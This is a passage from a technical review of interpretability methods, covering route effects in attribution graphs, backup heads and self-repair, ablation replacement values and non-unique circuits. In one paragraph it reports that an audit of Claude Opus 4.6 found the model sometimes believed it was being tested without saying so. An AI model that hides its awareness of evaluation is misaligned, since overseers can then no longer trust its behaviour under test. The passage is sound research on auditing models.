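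The extension explains much of why a head attended where it did, but it does not produce a score for the corresponding route. Each term in the formula is a product of two activations. If a pair of features contributes 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 to the attention score, removing either feature removes all 6, and if both are removed, restoring only one adds nothing. Routes r2 and r3 in the three-route network show the same pattern, so crediting "Aunt" and "Sally" separately requires a rule for dividing the 6.

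The attention a position receives also depends on the scores of the other positions. If two positions have scores of 2 and 0, the first receives 88% of the attention. If the second position's score rises to 2, the first receives only 50%, even though its own score hasn't changed. Kamath and colleagues can see the terms that lower the scores of other positions, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. Error nodes are also still a problem. In the multiple-choice example, they hid most of how the "correct answer" features arose.

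### Tests from 2026

Several later papers intervene on attribution graphs, but some do so in the replacement model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) ablates and amplifies features there with attention frozen, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* runs all its interventions in the model with transcoders in place of MLP layers. These experiments can show that a feature matters in the replacement model, which the graph describes, but they are not independent evidence about the original model.

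*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) comes closer to testing routes. It ranks the paths in a transcoder graph by the total attribution along them, selects the top paths that together make up a chosen share of the total, and adds random noise to the features on those paths. Disrupting this small fraction of paths substantially worsened the model's predictions, while the same noise on a matched random set had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller. In another test, keeping only the selected circuit and 3% to 4% of the strongly active features outside it nearly restored the output.

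Here the paths determined which features received noise, but the noise then affected every route through those features. The experiment shows that high-scoring paths lead to important features, but the comparison was with a random set, which is a weak baseline. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) found something similar for individual weights. Deleting the 10,000 weights with the highest scores did more damage than the average control in 16 of 18 conditions, even though, as the paper warns, ranking by absolute score can combine weights whose effects oppose each other.

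*DifFRACT* used a stronger comparison. Mazur and colleagues changed selected features while the rest of the image generator, including its attention, ran normally. People who did not know which images had been altered judged the results. With the same number of features, those chosen from the graph corrected a habitual colour more often than the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than features chosen because they were active at the same time. The graph evidently contained useful information about which features work together, but this again tests the selection of features and not the size of their scores.

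*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) provides the best figures for connections, though it uses a different linear decomposition. It scores how strongly each component of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, acts on all later attention heads or on all later MLP layers. The test removes the component's output from the input to those heads or those MLP layers, but leaves it available to everything else. Over 156 such removals, the rank correlation between score and damage within a layer was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLP layers. Because this tests communication between components, it is closer to a test of routes than any ablation of a whole feature. However, each removal still cuts many routes at once, and the scores are totals over 1,000 sentences, whereas an attribution graph concerns one prompt.

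None of these experiments switches a single route and compares the result with its path product.

Even the simpler task of predicting which feature will change an answer remains hard. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features in one model that both seem to represent "green". Suppressing one of them changed the model's answer about the colour of grass to "Red", but suppressing the other did not change the answer. The second feature feeds into features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about the code for green.

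The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given the texts that activated each feature most. Adding a list of the features immediately downstream improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. Connections help modestly, but the sample is small.

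Anthropic's team estimated in 2025 that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried. By December 2026 its priorities had changed. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into components and describing how these interact, but now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons have more to do with the demands of that work, such as investigating misbehaviour and detecting reasoning that models do not write down, than with the accuracy of attribution graphs. One of the team's newer tools, introduced in May in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), translates an activation into a written description. The team used it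 when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The tool describes what an activation represents but does not identify the route by which it affects the answer.

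## Whether a route deserves credit when a backup would replace it

An ablation can leave a model's answer unchanged either because the ablated component contributed nothing or because other components made up for its loss. Researchers call the second case self-repair. When it occurs, any method that judges a route by switching it off can understate the route's contribution.

In a standard philosophical example of this problem, Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle, and Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it. Her throw caused the bottle to break, but the breaking does not depend on her throw, because without it Billy's stone would have shattered the bottle a moment later. This is called preemption, in which one cause acts and prevents another from producing the same effect. If both stones arrive together, the case is called overdetermination, and the breaking does not depend on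 either throw alone.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability faces the problems of preemption and overdetermination because its causal methods test components by counterfactual intervention. The backup heads of GPT-2 are a known case of preemption. When Mueller wrote, no one had found strict overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component still makes a measurable difference.

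Mueller also warns that dependence along a chain is not always transitive. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Ducking depends on the boulder and survival depends on ducking, but survival does not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

Path-specific effects explain why the hiker's survival does not depend on the boulder. Let survival be 1 and death 0, and let the run with the boulder be the clean one. The route from boulder to ducking to survival has a noising effect of 1, because the hiker would have died without ducking. The direct route from boulder to survival has a denoising effect of −1, because the boulder kills a hiker who does not duck. The two effects add up to the total effect of 0. Confirming every link of a chain separately therefore does not show that the output depends on where the chain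 begins.

Mueller cites a condition from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern under which causation is guaranteed to be transitive from A through B to C. A must be able to bring about every value of B, and B must lie on every path from A to C. Every transformer component has a bypass around it, so the second requirement fails unless B is the entire residual stream. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a particular chain may still be transitive without meeting it. Mueller thinks a more general set of conditions is also unlikely to hold, but doesn't measure how often transitivity fails.

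### A network with a backup

A network with two components is enough to show preemption at work. X is again 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted.

- H1 = X.
- B = max(0, X − H1).
- The output is Y = H1 + B.

On the clean input, H1 is 1, B is 0 and Y is 1. On the corrupted input, everything is 0. Setting H1 to 0 in the clean run raises B to 1 and leaves Y at 1, so H1 has a noising effect of 0. B also has a noising effect of 0, because it was already off. Single ablations therefore miss both components when the backup fully makes up for the loss of H1, whereas Mueller expects them to find the component that acted and miss only its backup.

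Denoising is better at revealing H1's effect, since setting H1 to 1 in the corrupted run raises Y to 1. Patching B in either direction changes nothing, because B is 0 in both runs.

If each route gets its own copy of the input, as in the tree of the three-route network, then Y = x1 + max(0, x2 − x3). Here x1 is the copy for X → H1 → Y, x2 is the copy for X → B → Y, and x3 is the copy for X → H1 → B → Y.

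| Route | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Path product | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → H1 → Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X → B → Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| X → H1 → B → Y | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The −1 arises because H1's signal keeps B off. If only that signal took its corrupted value, B would add 1 to the 1 that H1 still writes, and Y would be 2. Noising all of H1 corrupts both of its routes, and their effects of 1 and −1 cancel, so H1 scores 0 even though neither route's effect is 0.

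An attribution graph of the clean run would omit B, which is inactive, and attribute the whole output to X → H1 → Y. This correctly describes that run, but it does not show that the output would persist if H1 were removed.

Route effects do not solve the problem of overdetermination, because when two routes are each enough to produce the output, each has a noising effect of 0. In the backup network, however, the suppression of the backup travels along a route, so a researcher can switch it separately.

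### Pinning the backup

Suzy's throw makes a difference again if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone never hit the bottle. The bottle then survives if Suzy does not throw. In the study of actual causality, which asks what caused a particular event, a fact held fixed in this way is called a witness.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues bring witnesses to language models. They noise a component M while pinning some later components W at their clean values, so that W cannot compensate:

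pinned effect of M = Y(clean run) − Y(clean input, M corrupted, W held at its clean value)

In the backup network, pinning B at 0 while corrupting H1 gives an output of 0, so the pinned effect of H1 is 1. This equals the noising effect of X → H1 → Y, and the same equality holds for any corrupted component M and pinned W. Because W keeps its clean value whatever its inputs, corrupting M can change the output only along routes that leave M and avoid W, while every other route carries the clean input. The resulting loss is, by definition, the noising effect of the routes that pass through M and then avoid W.

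For example, if we hold every later attention head fixed, a head can affect the output only directly or through MLP layers. Path patching from a head to the logits measures roughly this effect.

Pinning a component uncovers a contribution if that component was compensating for its loss, but hides the contribution if the component was relaying it. In the three-route network, noising H1 lowers the output by 5. With H2 pinned at 4, noising H1 lowers the output by only 1, which is the effect of r1. H2 was passing on H1's influence rather than acting as a backup, so pinning it discarded most of H1's effect.

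Researchers seldom know in advance which witnesses to choose, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many choices. They tried this averaging on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where backup heads can take over from the name-mover heads.

| Group of heads | Noising effect | Average with witnesses pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

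Plain noising ranks the backups far above the heads they back up, and pinning reverses the order. The pinned figures are averages over many witness sets, so 1.16 is not the effect of any one set of routes.

The same team built a search method, JuntaLearner, around this idea. It gives every head an adjustable score, draws sets of heads according to the scores, noises all the heads in each set at once, and raises the scores of heads in the sets that do the most damage when noised. The sets start large and shrink during training, so the method has a chance to find heads that matter only in combination.

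JuntaLearner's results give limited support for pinning. The team ran five tasks on each of three models and scored each ranking by how much damage removing its top few heads did. On a scale with a maximum of 1, JuntaLearner's default settings, which pinned nothing in any of the models, averaged 0.65, and plain noising of single heads averaged 0.64. After subtracting damage to other tasks, the scores were 0.48 and 0.47. The team estimated that pinning every eligible head made the rankings worse on all measures in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and that in Qwen3-1.7B it improved only the score that subtracts damage to other tasks.

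The relaying problem may be part of the explanation. Heads that detect a repeated name act through the name movers, so pinning the name movers blocks those heads' effect. The test also favours plain noising, since it removes the chosen heads and lets all the others respond freely. A ranking trained with the backups pinned doesn't account for that response.

### Removing the backups too

One can also remove the backups along with the heads they replace, instead of pinning them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for the same task in GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, setting the outputs of the removed heads to zero. In the intact model, the logit difference in favour of the right name is 2.57.

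| Heads removed | Drop in logit difference | Sum of single-head drops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All 11 | 1.30 | 0.67 |

Removing either group alone harms the model's performance little, but removing both harms it about twice as much as expected from the single-head effects. For random sets of the same size, the combined effect is roughly the sum of the separate effects.

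The backups in this experiment were already known. To find unknown ones, Gong and colleagues measure how much the output changes when they remove a candidate from the intact model, repeat the measurement with the name movers removed, and rank candidates by the growth in effect. In the backup network, removing B changes nothing while H1 is present and lowers Y by 1 when H1 is absent, so B's effect grows from 0 to 1. In GPT-2 small, this growth ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard attribution score computed from the intact model. Two other measurements of the intact model did about as well. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers scored 93%, and ranking them by how strongly they attended to the right name scored 96%, though the second ranking helps only someone who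 already knows what name movers attend to. When the team replaced the name movers with other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage at similar depth, the 94% fell to about 40%, so the method was detecting something specific to the name movers. Only four of its top eight heads were among the eight known backups, and someone must identify the primary heads before using it.

Gong and colleagues prove with a small example that standard scores from the intact model can fail to identify a backup. Let q be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are gone, and let the output be q + (1 − q)·b, where b is the activation of a backup. When q is 1, the output does not depend on b, so the backup has the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a unit that is not connected to the output. No score that uses only these three quantities from the intact model can distinguish the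 two.

The team also measured what each group of heads wrote directly towards the right name before and after it removed the name movers.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The heads listed as backups recovered 1.11 of the lost 2.52. Heads that nobody had listed as backups recovered slightly more, 1.16, mainly because they stopped pushing in the wrong direction.

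Finally, the team removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their clean outputs (a case of pinning). Freezing the backups increased the drop by 0.57, to a total of about 0.85. By the argument above, 0.85 is the noising effect of the name movers' routes that avoid the backups. Letting the backups respond reduces the drop to 0.28, so the routes through them contribute about −0.57, which corresponds to the −1 in the small network. Freezing eight random heads instead added 0.27 to the drop on average, but the results varied so much between sets that the comparison is loose.

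The name movers thus have at least three scores on the same task: 0.28 if every other component can respond to their removal, 0.85 if the known backups cannot, and 2.52 if we count only what the name movers write directly to the output.

### Opposition that was already there

The large shift among the other 133 heads raises doubt about whether "backup" is the right word. Some heads may have been counteracting the name movers all along, and removing the name movers may simply leave those heads less to counteract, without activating anything new.

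Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this explains self-repair in general. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the task of judging whether a statement was true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The team moved these core neurons by a controlled amount, called the dose, which is +1 at the neuron's own value, −1 at its value on the partner statement, and 0 halfway between.

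Ordinary ablation also sets a dose, although the experimenter doesn't choose its size. Suppose a neuron has activation 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. The midpoint is 4, and a dose of 1 or −1 moves the neuron from there to one of those two values. Setting it to 0 is a dose of −4, far past its value on the false statement. If the two activations had been 4.1 and 3.9, the same ablation would have been a dose of −40. Two studies that "remove" a component can therefore disturb the model to very different degrees, and the amount of self-repair they report will differ accordingly.

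At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each later unit supported the verdict. Between −1 and +1, the answer was close to a straight line:

contribution of a unit = constant + slope × dose

Of the 81 units they tested downstream of the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the unit worked against the core. According to the fitted line for one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the neuron lowers the margin for the right verdict by about 0.94 in the clean model, but by only 0.22 at a dose of 0, when the core is ablated. Someone who ablated the core would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.73 and might call this repair, although the neuron still lowers the margin for the right verdict.

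They then changed the dose of two name movers in GPT-2 small. Of the ten later heads in the published circuit, seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Five of the seven are known as backup name movers. L10H7, a negative name mover, had the steepest slope, seven times the next steepest, and probably accounts for some of the shift among Gong's other 133 heads.

Results from Gong and colleagues partly fit this picture. When they scaled the name movers down in four equal steps, the size of the backups' output rose by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%, with no sign of a switch. But B in the backup network also rises linearly as H1 falls from 1 to 0, even though B contributes nothing in the clean run. A linear rise therefore shows that the response is gradual, but showing that the opposition was already there requires a separate measurement in the intact model.

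That measurement matters for attribution graphs. Suppose X = 1, H1 = 2X, C = −H1/2 and Y = H1 + C, so the clean output is 2 − 1 = 1. Removing H1 takes away 2 but also removes C's −1, so the output falls by only 1. C is active in the clean run, so a graph would show it, with a path product of −1, but would omit B. Graphs therefore already contain much of the information needed to predict self-repair if most of it is standing opposition like C's, but not if most of it comes from dormant units.

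The evidence does not settle whether backup units more often have a standing role in the clean model or switch on only under ablation. Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words for true and false, which may favour units with a standing role. Curves predicted the results at intermediate doses better than straight lines did. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that a unit with no influence in the clean model could still switch on under ablation.

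The two papers also seem to disagree about one head, L10H6. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup, whose direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no measurable response in it, but they disturbed two name movers and measured total rather than direct contributions, so both results may be correct.

Normalisation does not seem to be the main cause of self-repair here. It could produce self-repair without any backup or opposition, because removing a component changes the size of the residual stream and so rescales everything else. But when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors fixed, the known backups kept about 81% of their growth.

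### What produced the answer and what would change it

How much credit H1 deserves depends on what the score is meant to measure. A score meant to identify what produced the output gives H1 all the credit, just as Suzy's stone gets the credit for the broken bottle. H1 gets none if the score is meant to measure what would change the output, because removing H1 changes nothing. People who disagree about the credit can still agree on every number in the backup network. They disagree about whether B should be free to respond, which further experiments can't settle.

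Whether the route deserves credit usually depends on the purpose of the attribution. If the purpose is to explain how a model reached its answer on one prompt, the backup B should stay at its clean value, since it took no part. The right figure is then the noising effect of X → H1 → Y, which the path product happens to match.

A researcher who wants to remove a behaviour should measure a component's effect with all other components free to respond, because they will be free to respond in the edited model. If H1 scores 0 on this measure, deleting it alone will not work, but the researcher still needs co-ablation to learn that deleting H1 and B together would. Gong and colleagues point out that an analysis of the intact model can appear to have located or removed a behaviour when the computation has merely taken another route. An auditor checking such a claim should therefore test for backups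 even if the original explanation was accurate.

Mueller suggests that it may be enough to keep the components that affect the output directly when editing or pruning a model. Predicting how a model will behave on new inputs requires more, including links that matter only to other components. Mueller's example is a circuit in Pythia-70M, a small language model, for continuing numbered lists. The published circuit included a feature for "the next item in a sequence" but nothing that fed into it, because the search had kept only features with a large enough effect on the output. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target and found features for single numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. The search also found features for numbered citations, which may reflect the texts in the sample more than how the model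 counts.

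## How route effects depend on replacement values and the choice of graph

Mueller's search for the list-counting circuit found a larger circuit when it targeted an inner feature than when it scored features by their effect on the output. Even when the target is fixed, a route's effect depends on which value replaces the route's signal and on the graph in which the route is a path.

### Five replacement values

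Switching a route off means putting something in place of its signal. Researchers mainly use five replacements:

- *Zero* removes the whole signal, including any part that is the same on every prompt.
- *The mean* over a set of prompts keeps the constant part and removes what varies.
- *A matched corrupted prompt* removes only what differs between two chosen prompts, such as Dallas and Oakland.
- *A random draw* from other prompts breaks the link between the signal and this prompt, but brings in information about a different one.
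- *An optimised constant* is the single value, used on all prompts, that keeps the altered model closest to the original.

In the three-route network, only route r3 uses the connection from H1 to H2. Suppose half of the prompts are clean and half are corrupted, and on a clean prompt a researcher replaces the input H2 receives from H1.

| Replacement | Value H2 reads | Output | Noising effect of r3 |
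|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Matched corrupted prompt | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Random draw | 0 or 1 | 1 or 5 | 2 on average |
| Optimised constant | 1 | 5 | 0 |

With the constant 1, H2 still passes on 4 when X is 1 and nothing when X is 0. H2 needs a signal from H1 to cross its threshold, but that signal doesn't have to vary with the prompt because X already does. The correct effect is 4 for the first question and 0 for the second.

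The same split appears in a language model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose between two cities as the capital of a country, and selected 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the individual effects, and zeroing the group had a similar effect on new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions left the answer unchanged. Their activations hardly varied between questions, with a typical deviation from a neuron's mean of 0.12, against a typical size of 2.53. The model's answers depended on the signal from these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carried information about the particular country.

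Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue for the optimised constant. A replacement can do damage by deleting information the model needed or by "spoofing", their term for inserting information that is false or clashes with the rest of the run. They compared the damage from each method for every head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. For the median component, the optimised constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as a random draw and 33.0% as much as the mean. Li and Janson attribute the entire excess to spoofing, because none of these replacements contains any information about the prompt. The gap was much smaller for values from matched prompts, with the optimised constant doing 88.9% as much damage. The argument is convincing if "importance" means information about the prompt. It does not help establish whether the model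 relies on a constant signal, because the optimised constant can restore that signal.

These choices matter more for whole circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the published name-completion circuit, which had recovered 87% of the model's logit difference when its discoverers replaced everything outside it with mean activations. Replacing edges instead of heads, using random draws instead of means, or ignoring token positions could move the score above 100% or below 0%. Seven earlier circuit studies had each used a different combination of such settings.

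Miller and his co-authors also found a case in which the correct circuit depends on the replacement. A Tracr program computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge belongs to the circuit if its value is replaced with zero, which destroys this information, but not if it is replaced with its value on a randomly drawn input, which leaves the information intact. Earlier researchers had treated the circuit defined by zero replacement as correct, and so judged three search methods that used or approximated random draws to be imperfect. All three methods perfectly recovered the circuit defined by random draws.

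Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much a conclusion can change when an analyst varies the settings within the range used in published work. The study ran 15,840 combinations of settings on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small and used a fixed rule to turn each resulting circuit into a statement about which layers performed the computation and how widely it was spread. Two combinations drawn at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that early layers performed the computation, and the next most common was that late layers did.

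Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which depended mainly on the combination of ablation method and type of corrupted prompt. Among circuits of equal size, statements about layers alone still conflicted 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. Standardising the ablation method lowered the overall disagreement rate only from 73.2% to 70.1%, while standardising the performance measure lowered it to 59.4%. The study covers one small model and one task, but its results are a reason for caution when reporting where in GPT-2 a behaviour happens.

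### Random draws and effects that no prompt has

Epidemiologists also use random draws, because trial data can then identify an indirect effect even when there is a recanting witness. An *interventional indirect effect* compares the average outcome when each person's mediator is drawn at random from the values it takes under treatment with the average outcome when it is drawn at random from the values it takes under control.

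Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, proposed that any measure of mediation should, at minimum, be zero if the treatment changes no one's outcome by changing their mediator. Effects defined by nested counterfactuals meet this standard, but interventional effects do not.

An example with two groups of prompts shows why. In the first group, changing the input changes component M, but M does not affect later components. In the second, the output equals M, but changing the input does not change M.

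| Group | M, clean | M, corrupted | Output | Effect through M, own values | Effect through M, random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the prompts | 1 | 0 | always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The other half | 0 | 0 | equal to M | 0 | 1/2 |
| All prompts | | | | 0 | 1/4 |

A draw from the clean runs equals 1 with probability 1/2, and a draw from the corrupted runs is always 0. In the second group, the output copies the draw, so the effect is 1/2 in that group and 1/4 overall, even though the input does not affect the output through M on any prompt. The effect in Miles's own counterexample can get arbitrarily close to 1/4 or −1/4.

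*When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues* (Yu, Ge and Elwert, 2024) derives the size of the error. For a randomised treatment and a mediator that is 0 or 1, the natural indirect effect minus the interventional one equals the covariance, across individuals, between the treatment's effect on the mediator and the mediator's effect on the outcome under treatment. In the example, each of these effects is 1 in half of the prompts and they are never 1 together, so the covariance is 0 − 1/2 × 1/2 = −1/4.

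Ordinary random-draw ablation has a similar weakness. Replacing M in the clean runs with values from other clean prompts raises the average output from 0 to 1/4. The increase shows that some outputs depend on M, but it doesn't show that the input acts through M.

Tyler VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen had anticipated such counterexamples and argued that they would arise only in "extremely unusual settings", where the two groups do not overlap at all. Miles answers that researchers must then state this as an assumption, and proves that the effect can have the wrong sign even with some overlap. In simulations by Yu and colleagues, simple, seemingly innocuous equations were enough to reverse the sign. A later paper, *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025), concludes that the interventional effect meets a version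 of Miles's standard only when it equals the natural indirect effect.

Language models may be more prone to the problem than patients, since one head can perform different functions on different prompts. Drawing replacements only from prompts in the same group would give 0 in the example, but Miles shows that this repair can fail when the treatment affects group membership. A simpler remedy in a model is to give each prompt the value from its own corrupted partner. The interventional effect is still the right quantity for comparing two policies that set M at random, and Miles suggests interpreting it this way.

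### Combinations that no input produces

Even a matched prompt can put a model into a state that it would never reach without intervention. In the three-route network, H1 always equals X, so on natural inputs H2 only reads z = 0 or z = 4. Noising r3 makes z equal to 3. If the threshold were 2.5 instead of 3.5, the network would give the same output on every natural input, but H2 would pass on the 3 and the effect of r3 would fall from 4 to 1. Training on natural inputs does not favour either threshold. The effect of 4 is correct for this network, but it depends on how H2 responds to z = 3, a value that no prompt produces.

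Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that unnatural states are hard to avoid when patching. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on it, but patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. Unless the natural activations form a box aligned with the axes, patching enough pairs will produce an unnatural state. The team found unnatural activations with all three common methods it examined.

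They call a departure harmless if later layers do not respond to it, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that is otherwise silent. In one of their examples, a small network assigns inputs to class A if a score is positive. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class-B activation turns the score positive, as intended. But in one of the two cases, the entire score comes from a unit that no natural input of either class activates, so the experiment appears to confirm a mechanism that the network does not use on natural inputs.

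Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a similar illusion in GPT-2 small when they patched only one direction within an activation. A two-coordinate activation (u, v) shows how it works. The output equals v, which is 0 on both the clean and corrupted prompts. The other coordinate, u, is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, but does not affect the output. Patching the whole activation changes (1, 0) to (0, 0) and leaves the output at 0. Patching only along the diagonal subtracts (½, ½), so the difference in u also changes v. The activation becomes (½, −½), and the output falls to −½.

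In GPT-2, patching such a direction in one MLP layer lowered the logit difference by 46.7%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching the whole layer raised the difference by 8%.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) defends the method. According to the summary in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), it argues in part that an explanation found this way still predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. This is a good argument if the goal is to steer a model, but it does not establish that the input normally acts through the patched direction. Grant and colleagues likewise say that the harm depends on what the researcher claims.

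Patching whole activations prevents the leak from u to v, but z can still take the unnatural value 3, because isolating a route requires combining signals from two prompts. Grant's team therefore recommends reporting how far an intervention departs from natural activations and repeating the intervention in varied contexts. They also trained an intervention method to stay closer to natural activations, which lowered a measure of the departure in a synthetic test from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. They warn, however, that a smaller departure does not guarantee that silent pathways stay silent.

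### The same computation in different graphs

The number of routes in GPT-2 small depends on the choice of graph, even though the model's computation is the same. If each layer's attention heads form a single node and each MLP layer is another, a route can use or skip each of 24 nodes, which gives 2^24 routes, about 17 million. If each head is its own node, there are about 10^17 routes. Counting routes separately by whether they enter a head through its queries, keys or values raises the number to about 10^22.

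A graph with coarser nodes gives less detail, but its route effects can still be correct. Merging H1 and H2 into one node in the three-route network leaves a single route with an effect of 5. That value is correct, but it doesn't separate the effects of r1, r2 and r3.

A different redrawing does introduce an error. Because H1 = X on every input, the rule z = 3X + H1 gives the same results as z = 4X. In a graph drawn from the second rule, r3 disappears, r1 has an effect of 1, r2 has an effect of 4 in both directions, and there is no interaction. This graph still gives the right output for every input, but it implies that setting H1 to 0 lowers the output by 1, when in the actual network the output falls by 5.

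Cross-layer transcoders shorten routes in a way that carries the same risk. Ameisen and colleagues use the normalised edges behind the influence score to calculate average path length, which is the average number of steps in a random walk backwards from the output, counting only walks that end at a word of the prompt. The three-route network has an average of 2.2, and the redrawn version has 2. The same measure fell from 3.7 edges to 2.3 when a cross-layer transcoder replaced separate transcoders.

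On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the layer-by-layer graph contains a path of length 7 in which each Copenhagen feature activates another. The cross-layer graph collapses these into features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, and it makes tracing less likely to fail because of one missing feature in a long chain. But Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the original model does amplify the signal step by step, the shorter graph misrepresents its mechanism.

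### Many circuits that pass the same test

Even when the graph is fixed, researchers may report different parts of it. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and tested every possible circuit in it. Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly when run alone, and each could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so networks that perform more tasks may be less ambiguous.

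Choosing the smallest circuit does not always identify a single circuit. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output, and the first two are equally small. Tests that change one component at a time can distinguish them. When the input is 0, setting B to 1 makes the output 1, which the circuit {A} cannot reproduce. Setting A to 1 rules out {B} in the same way, so only {A, B} passes every test.

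Pretrained language models show similar ambiguity. In Yavuz's second experiment, three models answered two-step questions, such as one about the villain facing the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying 12 neurons' activations from the question about the main character made a model favour "Simba" over "Scar". This kind of switch worked on 28 of 32 questions, and in 17 of those 28, either of two non-overlapping subsets of the neurons was enough. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the data.

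Researchers disagree about whether different circuits amount to different mechanisms. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, varying how common the words were. A direct comparison showed that the circuits had different edges, but they were largely interchangeable, and in models above 70 million parameters a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. Showing that the circuits were interchangeable required tests that kept only the selected edges. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, as many studies do, inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

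The median pair of Mahale's circuits shared 4% of its edges, and the circuits' successes and failures on individual prompts agreed barely more than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). Mahale's and Makou's results may be compatible, because Makou's team held the search method fixed and varied the words, whereas Mahale varied the replacement values and the measure of success, and so may have been testing the model on different tasks.

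### Arbitrary or relative

Claims about routes are arguably arbitrary. Méloux and colleagues fixed the behaviour, the type of explanation and the test, and still found explanations that contradicted one another. Listing every choice does not show that the choices lead to one answer. Learned features make the problem worse, because the nodes of the graph then depend on how the transcoder was trained.

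The opposing answer is that the claims are only relative to the question being asked. Miller and colleagues recommend zero as the replacement value for a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and the mean for one who takes that decision as given. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that interpretations cannot be unique, since they depend on the level of description, and argues that without this dependence no one could usefully say that two networks work the same way. Méloux and colleagues themselves allow that several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is prediction or control.

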